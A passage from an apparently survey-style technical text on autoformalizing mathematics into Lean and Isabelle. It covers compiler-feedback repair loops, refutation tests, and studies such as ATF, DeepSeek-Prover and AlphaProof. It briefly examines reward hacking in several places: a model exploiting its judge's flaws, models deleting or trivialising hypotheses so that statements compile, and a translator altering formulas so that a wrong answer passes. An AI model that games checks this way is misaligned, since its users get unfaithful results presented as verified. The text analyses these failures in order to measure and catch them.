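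Only human raters can tell whether a model has become better at translating or only at satisfying judges. Huang and colleagues reviewed 100 samples from each of two models by hand. For their own model, reviewers accepted 38.8% of the compiling translations and the test judge accepted 50.4%. For RAutoformalizer without their training, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 percentage points too high in both cases, and the researchers conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward. The comparison rules out a large effect, but it is between two different models. A direct test would have people rate the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

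In *ReForm*, human raters accepted 86.1% of the smaller model's final statements on MiniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet. The test judge had accepted 87.7% and 65.6%, so the scores reported for the finished model are about right. CriticLean, a specialized judge, was the judge in the training reward, so its scores are not the independent confirmation that Chen and colleagues present them as. It accepted 92.2% on MiniF2F, six points more than the human raters. On average, it also put the model 18.0 points ahead of its closest rival of the same size, compared with 14.8 points for the test judge. A model that had learned to produce some of the errors CriticLean misses would show this pattern, although the human ratings show that most of the model's measured quality is real.

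*MathForm* also had people rate translations of two sets of abstract algebra problems, and its model again came first. Yu and colleagues validated LeanScorer against human labels on a fixed set of translations. This does not show how well the scorer works on translations from a model trained against a similar judge.

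## Repairing formal statements from error messages

A compile filter throws away a translation that fails, and a compile reward makes the model less likely to write it again. A repair loop instead sends the failed translation back to the model with Lean's error messages. This needs no training and uses much more of Lean's output than the pass-or-fail result, but every edit can also change what the statement means.

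### The loop

In its basic form, the loop has four steps:

1. The model drafts a formal statement $y_0$ from the source text $x$.
2. Lean compiles the current version $y_k$ and returns the verdict $V(y_k)$ and a list of errors $e(y_k)$.
3. If $y_k$ compiles, the loop stops and returns it.
4. If not, the model receives the source, the failed version and the errors, and writes $y_{k+1} = M(x, y_k, e(y_k))$. The loop then returns to step 2, until it runs out of attempts.

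The loop ends at the first version that compiles, whether or not it is faithful.

Systems differ in how many attempts they allow and in how they use the errors. Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, allow three retries, while *FormalScience* (2026) allows up to 25 compilation steps. In *FormalScience*, the model rewrites the whole file after a syntax error, an unknown name or a missing module, while a separate agent patches the existing code after a type mismatch or an unsolved goal. The paper calls type mismatches and unsolved goals "semantic errors", but Lean detects them, and they have nothing to do with faithfulness to the source.

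A repair attempt can also fail to fix the reported error. In an Isabelle example from *MASA* (2025), GPT-4o received a syntax error in a definition of the softmax function. It improved the imports but did not fix the syntax error.

### A repair in Lean

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, print a complete repair. The source is a competition problem about a club with 100 members. Each member has had tea with exactly 56 of the others, and the 50 members of the board have all had tea with one another. The task is to prove that the club splits into two groups, in each of which everyone has had tea with everyone else. Slightly rearranged, the model's first draft was this:

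```lean
theorem tea_club (G : SimpleGraph (Fin 100)) [DecidableRel G.Adj]
    (hdeg : ∀ v, G.degree v = 56)
    (hboard : ∃ S : Finset (Fin 100), S.card = 50 ∧ ∀ u v ∈ S, G.Adj u v) :
    ∃ A B : Finset (Fin 100), A ∪ B = Finset.univ ∧ A ∩ B = ∅ ∧
      (∀ u v ∈ A, G.Adj u v) ∧ (∀ u v ∈ B, G.Adj u v) := by
  sorry
```

The members are the vertices of a graph `G`, and `G.Adj u v` means that `u` and `v` have had tea together. Lean stopped at the line about the board with the error `unexpected token '∈'; expected ','`. Mathematicians write "for all $u, v \in S$", but the Lean version in use accepts only one variable before `∈`. The model replaced the expression with `∀ u ∈ S, ∀ v ∈ S, G.Adj u v`. Lean had reported only the first of the three mistakes, but the model also made the same change for `A` and `B`, and the new version compiled.

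This edit is a good repair, because it changes the notation and leaves the meaning alone. Unfortunately, the meaning was already wrong. Nothing in the statement requires `u` and `v` to be different, and in Mathlib's `SimpleGraph` no vertex is adjacent to itself. No set of 50 members can therefore satisfy the hypothesis about the board, and the theorem is vacuous. A proof needs only that one hypothesis:

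```lean
  obtain ⟨S, hS, hadj⟩ := hboard
  have hpos : 0 < S.card := by omega
  obtain ⟨u, hu⟩ := Finset.card_pos.mp hpos
  exact (G.irrefl (hadj u hu u hu)).elim
```

The system then used a language model to check the meaning. The model rated the formalization as exact, and the paper presents it as a success.

Other edits would also have removed the error. Suppose that the conclusion correctly says "any two different members" for both groups. The hypothesis about the board could then become any of these:

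| Board hypothesis after the edit | What it says about the board | Resulting theorem |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ u ∈ S, ∀ v ∈ S, G.Adj u v` | Everyone has had tea with everyone, including herself | Vacuous |
| `∀ u ∈ S, ∀ v ∈ S, u ≠ v → G.Adj u v` | Everyone has had tea with everyone else | Faithful |
| `∀ u ∈ S, ∃ v ∈ S, G.Adj u v` | Everyone has had tea with at least one other | False |
| Deleted | Nothing | False |

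Deleting a hypothesis is an especially easy way to make a formal statement compile, since any errors inside it disappear too. *Sage* reports that models given only compiler feedback often drop hypotheses or make them trivial to get a well-typed statement. *FormalEvolve* tries to prevent this by prompting the model to fix only the compilation errors, keep the changes small and preserve the intended meaning. It uses a separate prompt to repair the meaning once the statement compiles.

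### Early loops in Isabelle

*Consistent Autoformalization for Constructing Mathematical Libraries* (Zhang, Quan and Freitas, 2024) describes a repair loop for Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory, and tests it on 274 statements from an existing library. A model first translated each statement using three similar library entries as examples, and a second step removed stray explanations and proofs. Isabelle then checked the result, and the first syntax error was sent back to the model for repair. This cycle ran for up to nine rounds.

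The loop helped a little, mostly at the start. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share of statements without syntax errors rose from 64.6% to 69.0% in the first round and to 70.8% by the ninth. For Mistral, a much smaller model, it rose from 28.1% to 30.7% and then 33.6% over the same rounds, a total gain of 15 statements.

Mistral's repaired statements also became less similar to the library's own versions. Their score for overlap in wording fell from 14.9 after the first round to 11.2 after the ninth, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's stayed near 38. The researchers suspect that the smaller model sacrificed meaning for correct syntax. Overlap in wording is a crude measure of meaning, but the explanation is plausible because the repair prompt omits the sentence to translate. The prompt contains the faulty code, the error and the three examples, so the model has to guess the intended meaning from the code.

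A follow-up paper, *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs* (Zhang, Valentino and Freitas, 2025), compared two kinds of feedback in Isabelle/HOL. In some runs the model received only a verdict on whether its code was correct, and in others it received the type, text and line of each error. GPT-4o improved with either kind, and the error details helped more on two of the three test sets. DeepSeekMath-7B, a small mathematical model, got worse on all three when it received only the verdict. Removing one kind of error from the definitions sometimes increased the number of other errors.

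Many of the failures could be fixed without a model. When GPT-4o formalized definitions from Wikipedia, 10.9% of its first drafts passed Isabelle's check. Replacing only the import lines with suitable ones raised this to 34.8%.

### Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback

The systems described so far give error messages to a model that was not specifically trained to use them. Guo and colleagues trained a model, ATF, to do so. As it writes, ATF calls one tool that runs Lean and another that checks whether the formal statement matches the meaning of the original.

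Running Lean separately on each statement took 6.2 seconds on average, too slow for large-scale training. The tool therefore checks statements in batches. It first rejects any with missing imports, unmatched brackets or no final `sorry`. Only about 2% of statements have these faults, but unmatched brackets and missing `sorry`s could make a whole batch time out. The tool then joins 20 statements with the same imports into one file, puts each in its own namespace to prevent name clashes, and uses line numbers to match errors to statements. If a batch fails, it runs the statements one by one. The average time fell to 0.8 seconds per statement.

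The consistency tool uses two language models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, to check whether the formal statement matches the source. Both must accept the statement, and if either rejects it, ATF receives that model's explanation. Guo and colleagues tested the tool on 800 problems, each with a correct formalization and subtly altered versions of it. The tool wrongly accepted 5.8% of the altered versions, compared with 8.3% and 9.5% for the two models separately, but it also rejected 40% of the correct formalizations.

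ATF must call Lean after every revision and may check consistency only once the statement compiles. It finishes when both tools accept. Guo and colleagues trained it from Qwen3-32B in three stages:

1. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote example runs with tool calls and revisions, and the model learned from 24,000 of them. The training skipped the tools' replies, so that the model would not learn to invent them.
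2. The researchers ran expert iteration on the remaining competition problems, keeping only successful runs with fewer than eight revisions.
3. The model still tended to repeat the same error several times in a row. The researchers collected 10,000 pairs of runs on the same problem, in which one run needed at least three fewer revisions than the other, and trained the model to prefer the shorter run.

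The third stage uses direct preference optimization. Let $y_w$ be the shorter run, $y_l$ the longer one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference model. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \alpha \log \pi(y_w \mid x),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$. The first term falls when the model shifts probability from the longer run toward the shorter one. It could also fall if both runs became less likely, as long as the longer one lost more, and the second term guards against that.

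Removing the tools from the fully trained model shows how much each one contributes. The table gives the share of statements that compile, followed after the slash by the share that also pass the consistency tool's check. CombiBench is the hardest of the three test sets and the least like the training data.

| Tools | FormalMath-Lite | ProverBench | CombiBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% / 72.9% | 73.9% / 60.9% | 50.8% / 23.7% |
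| Lean only | 97.9% / 81.1% | 94.3% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 41.7% |
| Lean and consistency | 97.9% / 94.5% | 94.3% / 89.8% | 86.7% / 65.4% |

On CombiBench, Lean's feedback raised the compile rate by 36 points but the accepted share by only 18, so half of the additional statements that compiled failed the consistency check. On the other two sets, about a quarter failed. Expert iteration had the largest effect of the training stages, raising the accepted share on CombiBench from 42.4% to 63.9% with both tools. Preference training added another 1.5 points.

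The last row overstates the benefit of the consistency tool, because the same tool guides the revisions and grades the result. Three human experts also rated 100 statements from each set. On CombiBench, they accepted 49% of ATF's translations rather than 65%. They accepted only 22% of those from Goedel-Formalizer-V2, the strongest rival, so ATF does lead. But the experts saw the tool's verdicts while rating, which may have brought their answers closer to it.

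Checking repeated attempts can increase the chance of accepting a wrong translation. The share of consistency checks that ATF passed fell from 69.5% on the first attempt to 8.8% on the eighth. Some decline is expected, since hard problems are the ones that reach an eighth attempt. But 8.8% is not far above the 5.8% of subtly wrong statements that the consistency checker accepted in its own test. If a translation stayed wrong through eight attempts and each had an independent 5.8% chance of being accepted, the chance of accepting at least one would be 38%.

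Other systems also require the meaning to be accepted before they stop. *ProofBridge* (2025) repairs a theorem and its proof together until both Lean and a language model accept them, for at most five attempts. In *Sage*, the critic also drafts a correction to the meaning, and the model receives this draft along with Lean's errors. On 175 previously unformalized International Mathematical Olympiad problems, *Sage* succeeded on 87.4% with four attempts each, compared with 19.4% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2. The two systems use different underlying models, so the feedback explains only part of the difference.

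### Eight systems on 227 statements

*Beyond Compilation* provides the most detailed measurement of how a repair loop affects meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested eight systems on 227 statements from university textbooks: 97 from algebra, 63 from topology, 48 from real analysis and 19 from complex analysis. The textbooks contain no formal versions to compare with. An output counts as accepted if it compiles and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each grade its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. In an independent sample, this rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases.

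Seven of the systems translate in one attempt without tools. The eighth is an agent in which GPT-5.2 can call Lean, search for Mathlib names and request drafts from Herald, a model trained for translation.

| System | Compiles | Accepted | Gap in points | Accepted among compiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 83% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 68% |
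| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 42% |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 47% |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 30% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 66% |

The figures for StepFun-Formalizer and the two Kimina models cover only 217 of the statements. The agent has the largest compile–faithfulness gap and by far the most accepted translations. A system whose outputs rarely compile can't have a large gap, so the gap is a poor way to rank systems. The last column shows how far to trust an output that compiles. By that measure, the agent's outputs are much less reliable than those of GPT-5.2 without tools, although the agent translates nearly three times as many statements correctly.

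An agent's run ends as soon as Lean accepts a complete statement, or after 24 steps. The prompt includes an instruction to check faithfulness before finishing, but nothing enforces this.

### What each tool adds

To find out which tool produces the gains and the gap, Zhang and colleagues ran the GPT-5.2 agent with every combination of the three tools, eight in all, on the same 227 statements. Each cell gives the compile rate and then the accepted share:

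| Other tools | Without Lean feedback | With Lean feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% / 19.8% | 89.4% / 55.9% |
| Drafting | 28.6% / 24.7% | 91.2% / 53.7% |
| Search | 48.0% / 35.2% | 83.3% / 58.1% |
| Drafting and search | 53.3% / 37.0% | 87.2% / 57.7% |

The main effect of a tool is the average change from adding it, taken over the four combinations of the other two. For Lean feedback, the compile rate rises by 65.6, 62.6, 35.2 and 33.9 points in the four rows, an average of 49.3. The same calculation gives the other effects, in percentage points:

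| Tool | Compiles | Accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean feedback | +49.3 | +27.2 | +22.1 |
| Search | +9.7 | +8.5 | +1.2 |
| Drafting | +4.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |

Compiler feedback is the most useful of the three tools for faithfulness, even though the compiler does not compare the formal statement with its source. A model often gets the meaning of a statement right but cannot write it in valid Lean, and error messages help it correct the Lean. Yet nearly half of the statements that feedback repairs, 22.1 of the 49.3 points, compile but fail the faithfulness check.

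Without any tools, 54 statements compiled and the judges accepted 45 of them. With Lean feedback alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback added 90 accepted statements and lost only eight of the original 45. But a user who relied on compilation to check the statements would receive 76 that the judges rejected, instead of nine.

The benefit of feedback varied by subject. In complex analysis, feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 64.5 percentage points and the share accepted by 47.4. In algebra, the gains were 45.4 and 21.4 points, so more than half of the newly compiling statements were not accepted.

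Search and feedback overlap because both help the model find the right Mathlib names. In one run, the agent looked up `Polynomial.IsConstant` and `Polynomial.isConstant` and eventually expressed "not constant" as `p.natDegree ≠ 0`, a correct translation. Search raised the accepted share by 13.9 points when the agent had no feedback, but by only 3.1 points when it did, and the smaller gain could be chance. In the runs with feedback, search also reduced the gap by 8.1 points and calls to Lean by about 30%. An agent that can look up a definition has less need to try variants until one compiles.

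Feedback doesn't always leave a wide gap between the share of statements that compile and the share the judges accept. When Gemini-2.5-Pro replaced GPT-5.2 in the agent with all three tools, fewer statements compiled (about 76%), but the judges accepted more (64.8%), a gap of 11.0 points. Stronger models may also need the feedback loop less, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each compiled over 94% of the statements in one attempt without tools.

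The GPT-5.2 agent lost some translations by stopping at the first success. With all three tools, it failed on 44 statements that it translated acceptably with another combination of tools. In 34 of these cases its output compiled, so Lean reported no further errors.

### Long runs

The number of steps a run takes is a useful warning sign. Zhang and colleagues pooled the four combinations that include Lean feedback:

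| Steps in the run | Runs | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 199 | 82.9% |
| 3–5 | 199 | 68.3% |
| 6–9 | 180 | 62.8% |
| 10–12 | 92 | 50.0% |
| 13–18 | 81 | 42.0% |
| 19–24 | 157 | 11.5% |

The sharp drop in the last row comes largely from runs that never produced a statement that compiled. Across all rows there were 111 such runs, and most of them probably continued until the 24-step limit. If all of them are in the last row, 46 of that row's runs compiled, and the judges accepted 18 of those. The acceptance rate among compiling statements would then fall steadily, from at least 83% to about 39%.

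This does not show that the edits themselves damage the meaning, because difficult statements take more steps and are easier to mistranslate. The judges graded only final versions, so the data can't separate errors in the first draft, like the one in the tea club problem, from errors that a repair introduced.

### When repairs mostly succeed

Dai and colleagues got a much better result with a newer model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 186 undergraduate exercises from ProofNet#. Letting the model retry with Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled from 59.7% to 75.8%. The share that compiled and that Claude Opus 4.7 judged to match a reference formalization rose from 51.1% to 70.4%. The number that compiled with the wrong meaning fell from 16 to 10.

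The error messages can't explain all of this improvement. Fourteen of the 16 wrong statements became correct, but their first drafts had already compiled, so a loop that stops when Lean accepts a statement would not have changed them. Either the second set of runs began with different drafts or the judge graded similar statements differently. The 30 statements that compiled only after retries are a cleaner test. Five of these, or about one in six, were wrong, compared with nearly half of such statements from the GPT-5.2 agent.

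The first drafts suggest a reason for the difference. Claude judged that 61 of the 75 drafts that failed to compile would have had the right meaning once their Lean errors were fixed. Repair is fairly safe when only the Lean is wrong, but riskier when the model has also misunderstood the statement or does not know how to express it, because the draft then has no correct meaning to preserve. The two studies also used different statements and judges, which may account for some of the difference.

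Dai and colleagues also tried a plain compile filter, which kept the first of four independent translations that compiled. It used about as many model calls as repair and did equally well, with 76.3% compiling and 70.4% correct. In their test, reading the errors therefore helped no more than extra attempts did. Zhang and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their agent without feedback could not compile a whole statement, so the 49.3 points measure the combined value of access to Lean, including the chance to try again, rather than the value of error messages alone.

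## Proving or refuting a statement to test its translation

When a repair loop stops, the statement compiles, but its proof is still `sorry` and nobody knows whether it is true. A prover can then look for a proof of the statement, a proof of its negation, a contradiction among its hypotheses, or a counterexample. These tests don't use the source text, but they can still reveal a mistranslation, because mathematicians usually know that the source is true, and a false translation of a true statement must contain an error.

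### Four tests on a small mistranslation

Suppose the source is "If $x$ is a positive integer and $x^2 = 4$, then $x = 2$", and a model leaves out the word "positive":

```lean
theorem root_two (x : ℤ) (hx : x ^ 2 = 4) : x = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The statement compiles but is false for $x = -2$, so a prover that tries to replace the `sorry` will fail every time. A developer can infer little from these failures alone, because provers also fail on true statements.

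Proving the negation settles the matter:

```lean
theorem root_two_neg : ¬ ∀ x : ℤ, x ^ 2 = 4 → x = 2 := by
  intro h
  have h2 := h (-2) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h2
```

The proof assumes the original statement, applies it to $-2$ and gets the false equation $-2 = 2$. The negation has to cover the whole statement, including the variable and the hypothesis, as it does in *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), which tries to disprove statements that its prover could not prove. Negating only the conclusion would give "if $x^2 = 4$, then $x \ne 2$", which is false for $x = 2$. The prover would then find no proof of either version, and the error would go unnoticed.

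To look for a contradiction among the hypotheses, the developer keeps them and replaces the conclusion with `False`:

```lean
theorem root_two_hyp (x : ℤ) (hx : x ^ 2 = 4) : False := by
  sorry
```

No proof exists, since $x = 2$ satisfies the hypothesis. The statement passes this test despite being wrong.

The last test searches for a counterexample without a full prover. In Lean, the tactic `plausible` does this:

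```lean
example (x : ℤ) (hx : x ^ 2 = 4) : x = 2 := by
  plausible
```

It draws random integers, discards those that violate the hypothesis and checks the conclusion on the rest. It starts with small integers, so it should soon reach $-2$. Isabelle's Quickcheck also tests concrete values. Another Isabelle tool, Nitpick, encodes the search for a small counterexample as a logical formula. A SAT solver then looks for true-or-false assignments to the variables that satisfy the formula.

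### Counterexamples from language models

These tools work well on integers and lists but poorly on much of mathematics. A random test can't easily generate a continuous function or check that a function is continuous. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a language model to propose a counterexample and then prove in Lean that it works.

Their training problems reproduce the mistake in `root_two`. They take a proved theorem with hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and conclusion $C$, delete $H_1$, and ask the model to prove

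$$\exists x,\ H_2(x) \wedge \neg C(x).$$

If $H_1$ is "$x$ is positive", the answer is again $-2$. Any counterexample must violate $H_1$, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. The model therefore earns partial credit for proving that some $x$ violates $H_1$, even if it can't complete the main proof. This method produced about 575,000 problems. Some have no solution, since a theorem may remain true without the deleted hypothesis.

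One trained model was tested on three tasks, including checking autoformalized statements. Across the tests, its first-attempt success rate was 47% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest competitor's. *Lean Disprove* describes a command that lets coding agents combine several methods, including random sampling, finite enumeration and external solvers. When the search finds a counterexample, the command assembles a formal negation for Lean to check.

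### What each outcome shows

The table compares four translations of the same sentence, assuming a prover strong enough to find every proof that exists:

| Translation | Proof | Proof of negation | Contradiction in hypotheses | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Yes | No | No | No |
| Omits "positive" | No | Yes | No | $x = -2$ |
| Assumes that every integer has square 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
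| Concludes only that $x \le 2$ | Yes | No | No | No |

A refutation is the most useful result. If the source is true, every faithful translation is also true, so a refuted translation must be wrong and can be discarded as safely as one that doesn't compile. The counterexample often shows where the mistake is, as $-2$ does when the translation omits the word "positive". If the source may be false, a refutation shows only that the source or the translation contains an error.

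A contradiction among the hypotheses usually means that the translation is vacuous, but a faithful translation can also have contradictory hypotheses. For example, "No rational number has square 2" can be faithfully formalized with the hypothesis $q^2 = 2$ and the conclusion `False`. The contradiction test would reject this translation once a prover proved the theorem.

A proof is much weaker evidence. It rules out false translations, but the first and last rows of the table are identical, so these tests can't distinguish the faithful version from the weakened one, even with a perfect prover. Finding neither a proof nor a refutation shows only that the prover wasn't strong enough.

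### The bias toward easy statements

*CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for applied mathematics, warns that a translation may compile while replacing the original exercise with "a nearby theorem that is easier to prove". A dataset that keeps only proved statements favors such replacements.

Suppose that 1,000 translations compile, of which 600 are faithful, 300 are false and 100 are vacuous or too weak. A prover proves 90 of the last 100, because they are easy. The faithful share of the proved statements then depends on how many of the faithful ones it can prove:

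| Faithful statements proved | Statements kept | Faithful share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (30) | 120 | 25% |
| 25% (150) | 240 | 62.5% |
| 90% (540) | 630 | 86% |

The share was 60% before the filter. For hard texts, keeping only proved statements makes the dataset worse, although it removes every false statement. More generally, if the prover proves a share $p_F$ of faithful statements and a share $p_W$ of all wrong statements, a proof multiplies the odds of faithfulness by $p_F / p_W$. In this example $p_W$ is 90 out of 400, or 22.5%, so a proof lowers those odds whenever $p_F$ is below 22.5%.

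Provers did have success rates that low in 2025. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested provers on 5,560 Lean statements that experts had checked, and the best one proved 16.46% of them with 32 attempts per statement. At that rate, the faithful share in the example would fall to about 52%. The provers were also much better at algebra than at calculus, so a dataset of proved statements would overrepresent algebra.

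Discarding refuted statements avoids this problem. If the prover refutes half of the 300 false statements, 850 remain and 71% of them are faithful. If it refutes all 300, 86% of the remaining statements are faithful. The filter loses no faithful translation of a true claim in either case. *Mathesis*, by contrast, favors provable translations, which introduces the same bias as in a dataset of proved statements.

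### Hypothesis rejection in DeepSeek-Prover

The Chinese company DeepSeek made early large-scale use of these tests in training a prover. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) took 869,659 competition problems and exercises from the internet and had their model translate them into Lean. The model then graded the translations, and the researchers dropped those rated "fair" or "poor". They also ran the contradiction test, which they call hypothesis rejection.

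One statement that failed the test concerned an angle $\theta$, but it also contained this hypothesis:

```lean
(h₀ : ∀ z : ℂ, z ^ 2 = -1 ∧ z ^ 3 = -1 ∧ z ^ 6 = 1)
```

The equations are meant to hold for a particular $z$, but the hypothesis applies them to every complex number. Setting $z = 1$ gives $1 = -1$, and the model proved `False` in one line.

The researchers found that at least 20% of the 712,073 statements left by the two filters were still incorrect. To avoid wasting computation on statements that have no proof, they searched for a proof and a disproof of each statement at the same time and stopped when either search succeeded. As written in the paper, the disproof keeps the hypotheses and negates only the conclusion. Taken literally, this search would miss the error in `root_two`. If the hypotheses contradict each other, both searches can succeed, so a disproof does not always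 show that the original statement has no proof.

Hypothesis rejection also misses contradictions inside the conclusion. One of the paper's sample theorems defines $f(x) = x^3 - ax - 1$ and concludes that if every $x$ with $f(x) \le 0$ is below $-1$ or above 1, then $a = 3$. The "if" part is false for every $a$, because $f(0) = -1$ and 0 is in neither range, so the theorem would also hold with $a = 4$ in place of $a = 3$. The test misses this because the only hypothesis outside the conclusion is the formula for $f$, which is consistent. The translation matches its source, and the source problem is itself vacuous.

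In another sample theorem, for every $n \ge 2$ there is a $k$ such that, *if* $f(k) = n(n-1)/2$, where $f(k) = k + 1$, a further condition holds. Any $k$ with $f(k) \ne n(n-1)/2$ makes this true, so the further condition never has to hold. The paper calls this formalization "semantically faithful and effective".

Sometimes the source is simply false. One problem asks for a proof that $D^2 = 154$, where $D$ is the determinant

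$$D = \begin{vmatrix} a & b & c \\ 1 & 4 & 9 \\ 3 & 1 & 2 \end{vmatrix} = -a + 25b - 11c$$

for nonzero $a$, $b$ and $c$. The model's translation assumed that all nonzero $a$, $b$ and $c$ give the same determinant, and hypothesis rejection caught the contradiction. The paper proposes a corrected version about one arbitrary choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$. That version is false too, since $a = b = c = 1$ gives $D = 13$ and $D^2 = 169$. The problem probably lost a condition before it reached the translator.

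### The negation filter in FormalMATH

Yu, Peng and colleagues used refutation to reduce the work of human reviewers. They generated translations with several models and passed them through four checks. The percentages are shares of all the translations they started with:

| Check | Share remaining |
|---|---|
| Lean compiles the statement | 92.4% |
| Several language models all accept its meaning | 32.7% |
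| No proof of its negation found | 30.1% |
| Human experts accept it | 21.7% |

For the third check, a program constructed each statement's negation, and existing provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 tried to prove it. In one statement, the only numbers greater than 1 with a certain property were 6, 9 and 15. A prover refuted it by taking $n = 7$ and working through the possible cases.

The paper's text says that the negation filter removed 1.6% of the statements, but the figures in the table imply 2.6%. Every language model had accepted these statements, and the experts then removed another 8.4%. If all the removed statements were mistranslations, the filter caught between a sixth and a quarter of the errors that the language models had missed. The other missed errors were either true statements with the wrong meaning or false ones that the provers could not refute.

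Refutation also took much less expert time than human review. Twelve experts at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medalists spent 22 days on the last check, at $6.89 per statement, and accepted 72% of the statements they reviewed.

### AlphaProof's training data

A faulty statement that is useless in a benchmark can still help train a prover. AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, learned mostly from such material. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how they used a language model to turn about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, translating each problem many times to raise the chance that at least one version was right.

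Shortly before the 2024 IMO, the translation system correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems and 64% of 50 Putnam problems, but only a third of the IMO combinatorics problems. These rates already include the effect of voting among candidate translations and quickly trying to prove or disprove them.

As in expert iteration, a prover can learn from a checked proof of a mistranslation. AlphaProof could also learn from the false statements, because a disproof of a statement is a proof of its negation. Xin and colleagues also trained their prover on both proofs and disproofs. In one comparison, their base model proved 31.2% of the MiniF2F test problems after training on Mathlib proofs and 42.6% after training on proofs of autoformalized statements. The second training set was 13 times larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, but the set was evidently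 useful despite its faulty statements.

During AlphaProof's training, a scheduler picked statements and assigned each attempt at random, half the time to prove the statement and half the time to disprove it. To form the negation, the system first moved all the hypotheses inside the statement, which avoids the flaw in the DeepSeek-Prover version. Hubert and colleagues set the chance of picking a statement according to its record:

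| Record of the statement | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| New, rarely tried or solved only some of the time | 1 |
| Still unsolved after at least 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

These weights also limit the bias toward easy statements. The scheduler almost stops choosing a vacuous statement once AlphaProof proves it reliably, so AlphaProof does not need to recognize that it is vacuous. The system drops a false statement after one disproof but keeps the disproof as training material. Failed attempts do not update the model, so a statement that AlphaProof can neither prove nor disprove mainly wastes computation.

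Mistranslations matter more when the aim is to solve a particular problem. Human experts wrote the Lean statements of the five 2024 IMO problems that AlphaProof attempted. AlphaProof solved three, and in a side experiment the translation system also formalized those three successfully.

Some of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. For these, a Gemini model proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6, the hardest in the competition. A statement may therefore be false even if a search fails to refute it, especially if the problem is hard.

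### Voting among verified answers

A proof assistant can also help choose among answers written in ordinary language. Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Trust*, did this in Isabelle for school and competition problems. The usual method at the time was a majority vote among many sampled solutions. They let only verified solutions vote:

1. Minerva, a Google language model, writes 64 solutions to a problem.
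2. For each solution, a language model adds the proposed answer to the problem, in the form "Show that it is 40", and translates the result into an Isabelle statement. It does this ten times.
3. The model also translates the solution into an outline of a formal proof, and Isabelle's automatic provers try to fill in the details.
4. If any of the ten attempts succeeds, the solution counts as verified. The system returns the most common answer among verified solutions, or among all solutions if it verified none.

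Two filters remove suspicious statements before the vote: the contradiction test and a check by the language model that the translation is faithful. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model wrote the solutions. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and the other two sets come from high-school competitions.

| Method | GSM8K | Number theory | Algebra |
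|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 48.6% | 12.2% | 33.3% |
| Vote among all solutions | 67.2% | 23.7% | 60.8% |
| Vote among verified solutions, Minerva translates the problems | 71.4% | 31.9% | 61.8% |
| Vote among verified solutions, GPT-3.5 translates the problems | 79.4% | 36.1% | 63.2% |

Better translation made a large difference on GSM8K, where the last three rows used the same solutions. The filters had smaller effects. Without the contradiction test, the number theory score with Minerva as translator fell from 31.9% to 30.7%, and without the model's own check on faithfulness it fell to 30.0%.

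The method can work with imperfect translations because a wrong answer usually gives a false statement, which has no proof. Occasional mistakes that let a wrong answer through do little harm if they are spread over different answers, but a mistake that the translator repeats is more serious. Zhou and colleagues give the example of $1 - 2 + 3$, which equals 2. If the model writes the 1 as a natural number, Isabelle evaluates $1 - 2$ as 0 and the whole expression as 3. Solutions with the wrong answer 3 then pass, and those with the correct answer 2 fail. If most translations contain this mistake, 3 can win the vote even when most of the original solutions gave 2.

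The translator also receives the proposed answer, and Zhou and colleagues observed that the translator sometimes changes a formula to make the statement correct. Accepting a solution if any of ten attempts succeeds increases this risk, because each extra attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass, as with ATF's repeated consistency checks.

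## Checks on meaning added to the compiler

Neither Lean nor a prover can detect when a true formal statement makes the wrong claim, so a check on meaning has to compare the statement with something else. Back-translation and language-model judges compare it with the source text, while equivalence proofs use a second formal statement that people already trust.

These checks can accept unfaithful statements and reject faithful ones, so measuring their accuracy requires both precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted statements that are faithful, and recall is the share of faithful statements that the check accepts. Recall alone is not enough, because a check that accepts every statement has perfect recall.

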